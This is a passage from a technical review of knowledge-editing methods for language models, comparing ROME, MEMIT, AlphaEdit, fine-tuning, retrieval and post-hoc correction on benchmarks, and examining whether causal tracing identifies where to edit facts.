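| No edits | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 618 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

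Fluency falls when the model repeats itself, so the fine-tuned model's 294 indicates severe damage. MEND barely changed the model. ROME's three scores were near 50%, as expected from a model that chooses between the old and new objects at random. MEMIT avoided both problems, but it lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by about 10 points. On GPT-NeoX, it scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%.

These edits inserted falsehoods, but the same paper also tested edits that insert true facts. GPT-J answered 26.4% of 10,000 zsRE questions correctly before editing and 96.7% after editing with MEMIT, with 89.7% on paraphrases. Fine-tuning reached 69.6% and 64.8%. Most of these edits therefore replaced answers that the model had got wrong, though the paper doesn't separate facts the model had learned wrongly from facts it had never learned. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed about the same under MEMIT,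 but zsRE rarely detects damage to them.

Two smaller demonstrations are closer to everyday repair. The researchers collected 289 stars from 18 constellations, and GPT-J placed 53% of them in the right constellation. After they edited it with MEMIT, it placed 86% correctly, a net gain of about 95 stars. About one star in seven was still wrong even though the edits supplied the answers, and the researchers report no paraphrase or locality tests for these edits. They also updated GPT-J with the results of the November 2022 US elections, after which it scored 100% on the edited prompts and 94% on paraphrases. Only some of the seats had changed hands, so some of these edits may have matched answers the model already gave.

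The 10,000 edits took MEMIT 7.4 hours, mostly to compute the target states one by one, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME and about half an hour for fine-tuning. The batch also could not give a subject two different objects for the same relation. Like ROME's edits, MEMIT's work in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is Apple's chief executive" and "Apple's chief executive is Tim Cook" need separate entries.

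### Keeping edits away from existing knowledge with AlphaEdit

MEMIT's main tests made all the edits in one batch rather than one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily as ROME and MEMIT edits accumulated. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributed this kind of decline to the trade-off in MEMIT's objective, which adds a term for preserving existing knowledge to a term for fitting new facts. The term for new facts can outweigh the preservation term in each round of edits, and the resulting errors add up.

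Their alternative is to allow only changes that have no effect on preserved keys. A change $\Delta$ leaves the output for $K_0$ untouched if $\Delta K_0 = 0$. To enforce this, they compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. The eigenvalue for each direction is the sum of the squared lengths of the preserved keys along it, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key extends in that direction. Collecting these unused directions as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ gives the projection

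$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top \qquad\text{with}\qquad PK_0 = 0$$

Multiplying by $P$ removes everything except the unused directions, so any change of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$. The set of such changes is called the null space of $K_0$. The objective no longer needs a separate term for $K_0$:

$$\min_{\Delta} \left\| (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \right\|^2 + \left\| \Delta P \right\|^2 + \left\| \Delta PK_p \right\|^2$$

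The first term fits the new facts and the second keeps the change small. The third protects the keys $K_p$ of facts edited in earlier rounds. The solution is easiest to compare with the version of MEMIT that Fang and colleagues used for repeated editing:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^\top \left( K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top + K_0K_0^\top \right)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P \left( K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I \right)^{-1}$$

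MEMIT penalizes changes to the layer's outputs for preserved keys, while AlphaEdit uses those keys to compute a projection that restricts the directions the update can take. The projection depends only on the preserved keys, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the only key to preserve. The one unused direction is then $(0.8, -0.6)$, and AlphaEdit leaves the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ unchanged. However, the edited key $(1, 0)$ now produces $(0.61, 0.39)$, which is only 39% of the way to the target $(0, 1)$. With the same penalty on large changes but no projection, it would get 50% of the way. The output for the unprotected key $(0, 1)$ also changes, to $(0.29, 0.71)$. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies the same problem in real models, where an edit can lose strength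 if its key has a large component in the directions that existing keys already fill.

In practice, the guarantee is only approximate. The method estimates $K_0$ from 100,000 samples, far more than a key has dimensions, so usually no direction is orthogonal to every sample. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is no more than 0.01. *BetaEdit* (2026) identifies this approximation as the source of growing damage to preserved knowledge over 2,000 edits.

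The original tests applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 rounds of 100:

| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J (6B) | No edits | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
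| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | No edits | 22.2% | 24.3% | 78.5% |
| | MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT in every comparison. The gap in edit success was large only on Llama 3, where MEMIT had largely broken down. On GPT-J, the main gain was on neighbouring subjects. Even with the projection, scores on neighbouring subjects fell by 8 to 22 points, so the theoretical guarantee does not extend to the facts most exposed to damage. A neighbour's key can have a component outside the directions that the Wikipedia sample covers, and the projection does not protect that component.

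On zsRE, 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit raised Llama 3's accuracy on the edited questions from 37.0% to 94.5%, while the same number with MEMIT lowered it to 34.6%. Fang and colleagues also report that AlphaEdit kept the model's scores on six general language tasks at their original level after 3,000 edits, while the other methods' scores were approaching zero after 2,000. Adding the projection to other editing methods also improved them, but *FisherEdit* (2026) raises the question of whether AlphaEdit's success comes from the projection itself or from the accompanying penalty on large changes.

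### What the diagnosis contributes

These methods use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, and they edit the same layers for every fact. Meng and colleagues made every ROME edit to GPT-2 XL at layer 18 of the subject's last token, and every edit to GPT-J at layer 5. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX. Later researchers often don't repeat the tracing. For example, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) relies on earlier work to choose layers 3 to 8 for GPT-J and 5 to 10 for a LLaMA model.

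This choice can matter. When MEMIT's developers edited attention layers or a set of late MLP layers instead, the results were considerably worse. Whether tracing picks the best layer is a separate, disputed question. But even a perfect choice would be a general finding about the model, based on facts it recalls correctly, and would not explain why it gets a particular fact wrong. A fixed position also doesn't allow for exceptions such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where ROME would still write to "Electric" although the tracing pointed to "Mitsubishi".

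The formulas don't explain the model's error either. The error enters only through $Wk_*$, the layer's current output, which the edit replaces regardless of the cause. ROME therefore makes the same kind of edit whether the model never learned the fact, learned it wrongly, or knows it but fails to recall it. In the Malaysian currency example, ROME would leave the attention head that causes the error unchanged and write a stronger signal for "Ringgit" into an MLP at the last token of "Malaysia". This could well correct the answer, but any errors the head causes about other currencies would each need a separate edit.

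Ignoring the cause is practical because the method works without anyone understanding the error. The 2022 comparison also included Knowledge Neurons, which locates each fact separately by using gradients to select up to about ten neurons. It made the new object more probable than the old one in only 28.7% of cases, little better than no edit at all. This shows that a more specific diagnosis can lead to a worse repair when the rule for changing the weights is weaker. Much of ROME's success may come from the search for $v_*$, which keeps adjusting the layer's output until the model gives the desired answer. The comparison doesn't show that diagnosing each fact is useless, because it tested only one such method, with default settings, and that method was originally developed for a different kind of model.

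ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all need the desired answer as an input, as do fine-tuning and correcting the fact in the prompt.

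## How weight edits hold up on real errors, against fine-tuning and retrieval

A fair comparison would test each method on the same native errors and give it the same correct answers. Most published scores don't come from such a comparison, because the test sets include many questions that the model could already answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, checked three common test sets and found that the unedited Llama2-7B already answered 37% to 61% of the questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it scored 96% to 97%, but those scores include the questions it had answered correctly before the edit.

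### Editing facts that a model gets wrong

Huang and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench, which consists only of native errors. They collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, on 26 topics such as countries and brands. They removed triples whose question has more than one right answer, turned the rest into questions and put them to Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. Each model got between 12,619 and 14,366 questions wrong. The researchers sampled about 2,000 of these errors per model, so every method starts from a score of zero on the original questions.

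For example, Llama3-8B gave the wrong name for the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, which is El Cerro del Aripo. The benchmark tests the correction of this error in five ways:

| Dimension | What the edited model has to do |
|---|---|
| Efficacy (reliability) | Answer the original question correctly |
| Generalization | Answer a rewording, two yes-or-no questions, a multiple-choice question and the reverse question (which country has this peak?) |
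| Portability (propagation) | Answer questions that build on the fact, such as which mountain range the highest point belongs to |
| Locality | Give the same answer as before to another question about the subject, such as the country's capital |
| Robustness | Stand by the new answer when the user insists, up to ten times, that it is wrong |

Huang and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT with five other methods, three of which are kinds of fine-tuning. FT-L and FT-M both train a single MLP layer. FT-L strictly limits how far the weights may move, and FT-M trains only on the words of the new answer. LoRA trains small additional matrices and freezes the original weights. The other two methods don't change the weights. One states the correct fact in the prompt, and the other, GRACE, stores corrections in a separate memory and substitutes them when a similar input comes up.

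On the original question, the methods generally ranked, from worst to best, FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, the prompt and GRACE. FT-M scored nearly 100% on the older test sets but about 60% on the native errors of Llama2-7B and Mistral. MEMIT's score fell similarly.

Results on the other tests were worse. The unedited models already got some of the generalization questions right, so whether the error appears depends partly on the wording. Apart from the prompt, every method raised these scores only slightly or lowered them, and GRACE clearly lowered them. Most edited models did worse than the unedited ones on questions that build on the corrected fact. Weight edits did best on robustness. On Llama3-8B and Mistral, corrections made with ROME and MEMIT stayed almost as strong over ten rounds of objections, while facts from the prompt or from GRACE held up poorly. But on Llama2-7B, no method's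 corrections held up.

HalluEditBench doesn't sort errors by cause, so the scores can't show which kinds of native error weight edits correct best.

### How the usual scoring inflates success

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, also tested native errors and examined how editing papers calculate their scores. Their test set, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering benchmarks. They edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly, which left 10,467 for Llama-3-8B.

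Most editing papers use teacher forcing. When the model predicts one token of the answer, the scoring program supplies all the earlier tokens of the *right* answer, whatever the model would have written. In normal use, the model has to continue from its own words. If $q$ is the question, $y^*$ the right answer and $\hat y$ the model's output, the predictions for token $j$ are

$$\text{teacher forcing: } \hat y_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid q,\, y^*_{1}, \ldots, y^*_{j-1}) \qquad \text{free generation: } \hat y_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid q,\, \hat y_{1}, \ldots, \hat y_{j-1})$$

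As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, teacher forcing feeds the model the question and the whole correct answer together, so that every prediction can be read off in one pass. The score is then usually the share of tokens that match. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the edited model would begin its answer with "Marie". The test marks this word wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm". The model can now easily predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen", so it scores two thirds (counting each name as one token) on a question it would have got wrong on its own.

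Yang, Sun and colleagues compared this with a more realistic test. They put an instruction before the question, let the model write freely until it stopped, and asked another language model whether the answer was right. These are the results for single edits to Llama-3-8B, where ROME is a later version with a bug fix:

| Method | Native errors, usual scoring | Native errors, realistic scoring | CounterFact, realistic scoring |
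|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 87.7% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 88.2% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 91.6% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

WISE stores edits in a separate copy of some of the weights. The paper's headline comparison is 38.5% against about 96%, but the 38.5% is an average over six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, including GRACE at 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5% on that model. Applied one edit at a time, ROME therefore corrects more than half of native errors even under realistic conditions, which is much worse than the older papers suggest but still useful.

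The last two columns compare inserting a falsehood with correcting an error. With the same model and scoring, ROME's success rate was 19 percentage points lower on native errors than on counterfactual edits. The gap was 25 points on Llama-2-7b-chat and 31 on Mistral-7b. Native errors may be harder to edit, but the questions and answers in QAEdit are also more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Either way, CounterFact scores are a poor guide to how often an edit will correct a native error.

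To find out which part of the scoring mattered most, Yang, Sun and colleagues changed one part at a time on a sample of 3,000 native errors:

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| And with free generation | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| And with a language model as judge | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
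| And with the model deciding when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

ROME's final score here is lower than its 69.1% on the full set, so the table is more useful for the size of each drop than for the scores themselves. Ending teacher forcing accounts for 18% to 29% of the total drop in this sequence, and no longer cutting the output off at the length of the right answer accounts for 40% to 53%. The two problems are related because teacher forcing also fixes the output's length.

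Without the cutoff, edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. Some repeat "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Asked about April Fools' Day, another gives the target answer, April 1st, then adds that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. These outputs are faulty, but some still contain the corrected fact, so the realistic score may understate how often the edit changed what the model recalls.

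The scoring also helps explain why GRACE came first in HalluEditBench's efficacy test and last here. The efficacy test reuses the exact question from the edit. Adding an instruction before the question lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. Some newer work has changed its evaluation accordingly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core test and notes that many editing methods still do much worse on it, particularly after aggressive changes to the weights.

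### Damage to other answers

HalluEditBench tests locality with questions about the same subject as the edit. On Llama3-8B and Mistral, every method except FT-M and the prompt left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. Yang, Sun and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits, but they used unrelated questions from zsRE.

Both results may be right, because a ROME edit affects other facts more when their keys overlap with the edited fact's key. Questions about the capital and the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago should produce similar keys at the end of the country's name, so the edit will change the layer's output by a similar amount for both. A question about London produces a quite different key. HalluEditBench also uses a strict measure that counts any changed answer as damage, even if a wrong answer becomes right. Still, anyone who corrects a fact should check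 the model's other answers about the same subject first.

Earlier work had already raised concerns about such damage. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed a stricter locality benchmark in 2023, and Rosati and colleagues developed a test of edits in long answers in 2024. Huang and colleagues also cite *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, a 2024 paper which found that even one edit could significantly lower a model's scores on mainstream benchmarks. Researchers traced a problem in the original ROME to code that handled the subject's key inconsistently. Yang, Sun and colleagues tested the corrected version, R-ROME.

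The correction doesn't prevent damage from building up over many edits. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits to native errors in sequence, ROME's success rate under realistic evaluation was 0.1% on all three models, and MEMIT's was no higher than 0.2%. Models edited with ROME kept less than 3% of their unrelated answers. FT-M retained 23% to 53% of its corrections but at most 20% of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but corrected only about 2% of the errors.

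MEMIT did somewhat better with larger batches and best when it made all the edits at once, but even then it corrected fewer than 30% of 1,000 errors. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, the first batch was mostly successful until later batches began to undo it. Each new batch also worked less well than the one before.

### Fine-tuning on all the corrections together

Fine-tuning has long been the weak baseline in editing papers. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) that this is because researchers trained the model in an unusual way. They trained it on one correction until it learned the new answer, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through the whole collection several times, in small batches.

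Yang, Tang and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 3 on 1,000 zsRE corrections, which they divided into five groups. When the model trained on one correction at a time, it ended up with 96% of the corrections in the last group but only 51% of those in the first. When it trained on the whole collection five times, it learned 97% to 99% of each group. Averaging the updates over larger batches also reduced the damage to the model's general abilities. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reported that standard fine-tuning, with two small changes, could match or beat specialized editors at making many edits together. One of the changes was to train only on the words of the new answer.

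The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains a small part of the model, usually one weight matrix. Yang, Tang and colleagues chose this part by trial and error instead of causal tracing. They compared the method with specialized editors, including two from 2025. RLEdit trains a second network by reinforcement learning to predict weight changes, and UltraEdit is designed for very fast edits. The table shows results after 3,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to Wikidata. The models generated their answers freely, and general ability is an average over five standard benchmarks.

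| Method | Llama 3 (8B): edited questions | Paraphrases | General ability | Mistral (7B): edited questions | Paraphrases | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | 57.3% | – | – | 44.8% |
| MEMIT | 10.8% | 10.8% | 23.6% | 12.5% | 10.1% | 18.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.7% | 51.2% | 54.1% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 14.7% |
| RLEdit | 71.1% | 63.3% | 57.3% | 60.8% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| UltraEdit | 72.7% | 65.4% | 58.0% | 33.9% | 27.0% | 25.4% |
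| LocFT-BF | 98.9% | 73.8% | 56.9% | 98.9% | 75.0% | 42.4% |

The newer editors improve on MEMIT. On Llama 3, all three preserved most of the model's general ability and stored about two thirds or more of the corrections. All three were less dependable on Mistral, where AlphaEdit failed almost completely. In a separate test, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit declined sharply in general ability after more than 20,000 edits. LocFT-BF stored 99.8% of 100,000 zsRE corrections in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It scored 57.6% on paraphrases, and the model's general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

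LocFT-BF had the advantage of being able to revisit all 3,000 corrections, while the other methods received them in sequence. To add a correction later, users have to keep the whole list and retrain. This is often practical, since retraining Llama 3 on 3,000 corrections takes about 27 minutes, or about half a second per edit. LocFT-BF also did worse than MEMIT on CounterFact's paraphrases, scoring 33.2% against 48.5% on Llama 3 and 11.8% against 40.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. These paraphrases put irrelevant text before the question, and Yang, Tang and colleagues report that training on similar examples closes the gap.

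A larger gap in the evidence is that the main comparison measures general ability but not locality, meaning whether the training changed related facts. This matters because FT-M caused heavy losses of unrelated answers in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, although it was trained there on one correction at a time. LocFT-BF's effect on nearby facts remains uncertain until someone tests it with HalluEditBench's locality questions.

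### Supplying the fact at run time

HalluEditBench offers the best-matched comparison between weight edits and stating the correction in the prompt, because it tests both on the same models and errors. The prompt scored higher than ROME, MEMIT and all three kinds of fine-tuning on the original question, and it was the only method to clearly improve the generalization scores. It also left about 60% of Llama3-8B's other answers unchanged, more than most methods did, but the changes to the rest show that text in the prompt can have side effects too.

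In practice, a system with many corrections has to find the relevant one for each question. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, using the full WikiBigEdit collection of 506,035 questions about facts that Wikidata editors added or changed between February and July 2024. The models tested couldn't answer 82% of these questions beforehand. The researchers used a simple form of retrieval-augmented generation. They stored each question with its answer, and when a new question came in, they added the two most similar stored questions and their answers to the prompt.

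Averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, retrieval was nearly perfectly accurate on the stored questions, as expected, since the system could look up the exact question. The scores on reworded questions (78.6%) and on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or detective (66.2%) are more informative. Retrieval also left unrelated answers largely intact. Responses took at most twice as long, even with the whole collection stored.

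ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates on Llama-2-7b. WISE did not collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model. Continual fine-tuning with LoRA did better than these editors for about the first 100,000 updates and then declined. When Thede and colleagues blended the newly trained weights with the older ones after each round, the model kept learning over the whole collection, but it never performed nearly as well as retrieval.

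Retrieval also has a form of forgetting. Accuracy on rewordings of older questions falls as the store grows, because the system retrieves similar but irrelevant entries instead of the right ones. Retrieval also does little for questions that combine two updated facts. The system found both facts only 10% of the time, partly because the question doesn't name the entity that links them.

It isn't clear whether retrieval would beat the improved fine-tuning. LocFT-BF scored 73.8% on paraphrases and retrieval scored 78.6%, but the first figure comes from Llama 3 alone after 3,000 edits and the second from five models over about half a million. A fair test would use the same model, corrections and scoring for both, with rewordings different enough from the stored questions to make retrieval difficult.

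### Correcting the answer afterwards

All the repairs so far require knowing which facts the model gets wrong. Post-hoc correction instead checks a finished answer against outside sources and rewrites the parts that fail the check. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind that works without access to the model's weights.

The system splits an answer into short claims and retrieves evidence for each one, for example from Google Search. A separate model then estimates whether each piece of evidence supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the pieces of evidence agree with one another. The system combines these estimates in a graph of probabilities, which describes claims and documents rather than the model's internals, as an attribution graph would. A claim counts as true if its probability is above 0.5, false if below, and unverified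 if exactly 0.5. A language model then rewrites the answer using the doubtful claims and the relevant evidence.

The main measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the sources support:

$$\mathrm{Pr}(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported claims in } y}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises precision, and repeats until the answer is good enough or stops improving. In one worked example, precision rose from 0.42 to 0.93, although one claim was still wrong. Deleting doubtful claims also raises precision without supplying a correct fact, so the researchers also counted how many supported claims remained.

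Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that FactCorrector has better factual precision than two earlier post-hoc methods, RAC and CRITIC, without a loss of relevance. But the evaluation is partly circular, because the same program finds the errors, selects which rewrites to keep, and scores the final answers, so its mistakes can count as improvements. FactCorrector also produced the corrections in their new benchmark, VELI5, and the researchers had a language model insert errors into half of the benchmark's answers. Two of the other test sets, 183 biographies written by ChatGPT and a Llama model's 200 answers to history questions, are closer to the errors that models make on their own.

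These results are not directly comparable with those from HalluEditBench or QAEdit, where each question has one short answer and the edit supplies it. The method adds a way to correct errors that nobody has listed in advance, provided the sources contain the right information, but it must repeat the check for every answer because the model itself never changes.

### When a weight edit is worth making

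For most systems that can look up facts, supplying the correction at run time is the safer choice. It beat weight edits in both matched comparisons, and anyone can inspect, update or delete an entry in the store. It also suits facts that change often, such as who holds an office, and unlike weight editing, it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

A weight edit makes more sense when the model has to work without a store of facts, for instance on a device with no connection, or when the extra response time from retrieval matters. It also suits developers who release a model's weights and don't control the prompts that others will write. If users are likely to dispute a correct answer, the results for ROME and MEMIT on Llama3-8B and Mistral also support using an edit, though the failure on Llama2-7B means each model needs its own test.

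The choice of method then depends on the number of corrections. For a few stable facts, ROME or a single batch of MEMIT edits may be enough, as long as someone tests the model with free generation and checks its other answers about the same subjects. For hundreds or thousands, the evidence favours fine-tuning on the whole list at once and retraining when the list grows. If the model needs to draw conclusions from a corrected fact, neither approach is reliable yet, and the correction should include the most important consequences as separate facts.

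## Whether locating a fact tells you where to edit it

Locate-then-edit methods rest on a short argument:

1. Causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact.
2. An edit works best in the place where the model stores the fact.
3. Causal tracing should therefore decide where to edit.

To support the claim that tracing shows where to edit a fact, Meng and colleagues showed that ROME works best, on average, in roughly the layers that tracing highlights on average. But both averages can peak in the middle of the network for unrelated reasons. If the claim is correct, it should also hold for individual facts. When tracing places one fact in layer 6 and another in layer 17, editing the second should work better in layer 17 than in layer 6.

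### Testing the argument fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J. They started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and then edited the fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They count layers from 1, so ROME's usual layer in GPT-J is layer 6 here. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

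To compare facts with one another, they expressed both results as fractions of the largest possible change. For layer $\ell$,

$$T_\ell = \frac{P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)}{P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)} \qquad\quad R_\ell = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{unedited}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{unedited}}(o^*)}$$

The tracing effect $T_\ell$ is 1 if restoring the layer brings back all the probability that the true object lost. The rewrite score $R_\ell$ is 1 if the edited model assigns probability 1 to the new object.

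If the argument holds, ROME's rewrite score should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6 the two had a slight negative correlation (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions, in which the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

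ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer. The 94.7% therefore doesn't mean that ROME needs a carefully chosen layer.

Hase and colleagues then tested whether tracing results would be more closely connected to editing success on other editing tasks. Tracing starts from a corrupted prompt and restores a true answer, whereas ROME starts from a normal prompt and inserts a false one, so they defined four more tasks, some closer to tracing. They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column of the table shows the largest increase in explained variance from tracing across the four methods.

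| Task | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false object more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true object less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true object more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make the true object likely even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

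Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it shares its input, target and aim with tracing. Of the five editing tasks, it showed the strongest relation between tracing results and editing success, and the effect was statistically significant. Even so, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

The result held in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and with another way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it is unlikely that tracing failed only because most facts are spread so widely that any layer contains part of them.

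### Why a trace may not point to the best place to edit

One explanation is that tracing measures activations, while an edit changes weights. An MLP's output depends on both its weights and its input. If restoring the output of layer 17 brings back "Seattle", the weights in that layer may hold the fact, or they may pass on something that earlier layers have already looked up. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information while it processes a prompt, which is a different question from where to intervene. The Fact Forcing result fits this explanation, because the relation grew stronger when the editing task resembled tracing. But the explanation is incomplete, since tracing still added only 3.2 points.

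An edit in one layer may also override what other layers contribute. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition anywhere can outweigh the rest. Suppose layers 15, 16 and 17 each raise the logit of "Paris" by 2 relative to "Rome", and nothing else favours either word (the numbers are invented). An edit at layer 6 that raises "Rome" by 7 puts it ahead by 1, although the weights that favour "Paris" haven't changed. This example is simplified, because real edits also affect the input to later layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. They find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

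An edit can override a fact without removing it. If the original association is still in the weights, the model may revert to it when a question relies on the fact in a different way.

Success on a single prompt may also be too easy a target to expose a bad location. ROME scores close to the maximum at almost every layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' other measures partly answer this objection. On paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores, and tracing added 2.4 points. On neighbouring subjects, the figures were 1.1% and 0.5 points. Tracing therefore added little even when the choice of layer left most of the variation unexplained. However, the paraphrases kept the subject's exact wording and asked for the same kind of completion, so they weren't a severe test either.

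The best layer to edit also depends on the measure used. Hase and colleagues checked how much each edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, and editing later layers usually did better on this measure. The other scores mostly showed the opposite.

### Successful edits in arbitrary places

If overriding is that easy, a well-designed edit should also work at randomly chosen locations. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on truthfulness, which is a general tendency rather than a single fact. They started from Inference-Time Intervention, an existing steering method. This method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to separate true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output.

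With this method, editing the 16 selected heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch repeated the random draw 16 times, and the difference was far too large to be chance ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). This would usually be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. But the method computes its vectors from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe probably also gets a poor vector. The difference could therefore be due to the quality of the edit as much as its location.

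To separate the two, they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the model to prefer true answers to false ones, but let the training change only the chosen heads. At each layer, the edit adds

$$\left( a \cdot o \right) \sum_{h \in H} W_h\, b_h$$

to the residual stream, where $H$ is the set of chosen heads in that layer, $o$ is the combined output of all the layer's heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix that writes head $h$'s output into the residual stream. Training sets $b_h$, which determines the direction of the change, and $a$, which adjusts its strength to each input.

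With these optimised edits, the selected heads did about as well as training that could change the attention output of every head. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads drawn at random and found five that each matched the unrestricted training, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The selected heads kept a small advantage only when the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own.

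ROME optimises its edit too, by searching for $v_*$, which may be why it works at so many layers. The result for random heads also weakens a common check on a diagnosis, in which researchers edit the component they identified and take a successful edit as confirmation.

### Facts planted in known weights

These experiments don't show whether location is unimportant or whether researchers can't find the right location. Work on unlearning, which tries to remove information from a trained model, allows a cleaner test because researchers can plant facts in weights they choose and then see whether knowing the location helps to remove them.

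Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps remove it. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They first trained all of each model's parameters on 90% of the questions. They then taught it the other 10%, but let this training change only a random tenth of the value vectors in the MLPs. Finally, they tried to remove the facts planted in those vectors, once by changing only those vectors and once by changing an equally large random set elsewhere.

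Knowing the location made no reliable difference with any of four unlearning methods. For one method on Llama, the score for balancing forgetting against retention (higher is better) was 0.619 in the correct region and 0.625 in a random one. No $p$-value fell below 0.3 in any comparison. Five random seeds per comparison are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the average scores were also very close.

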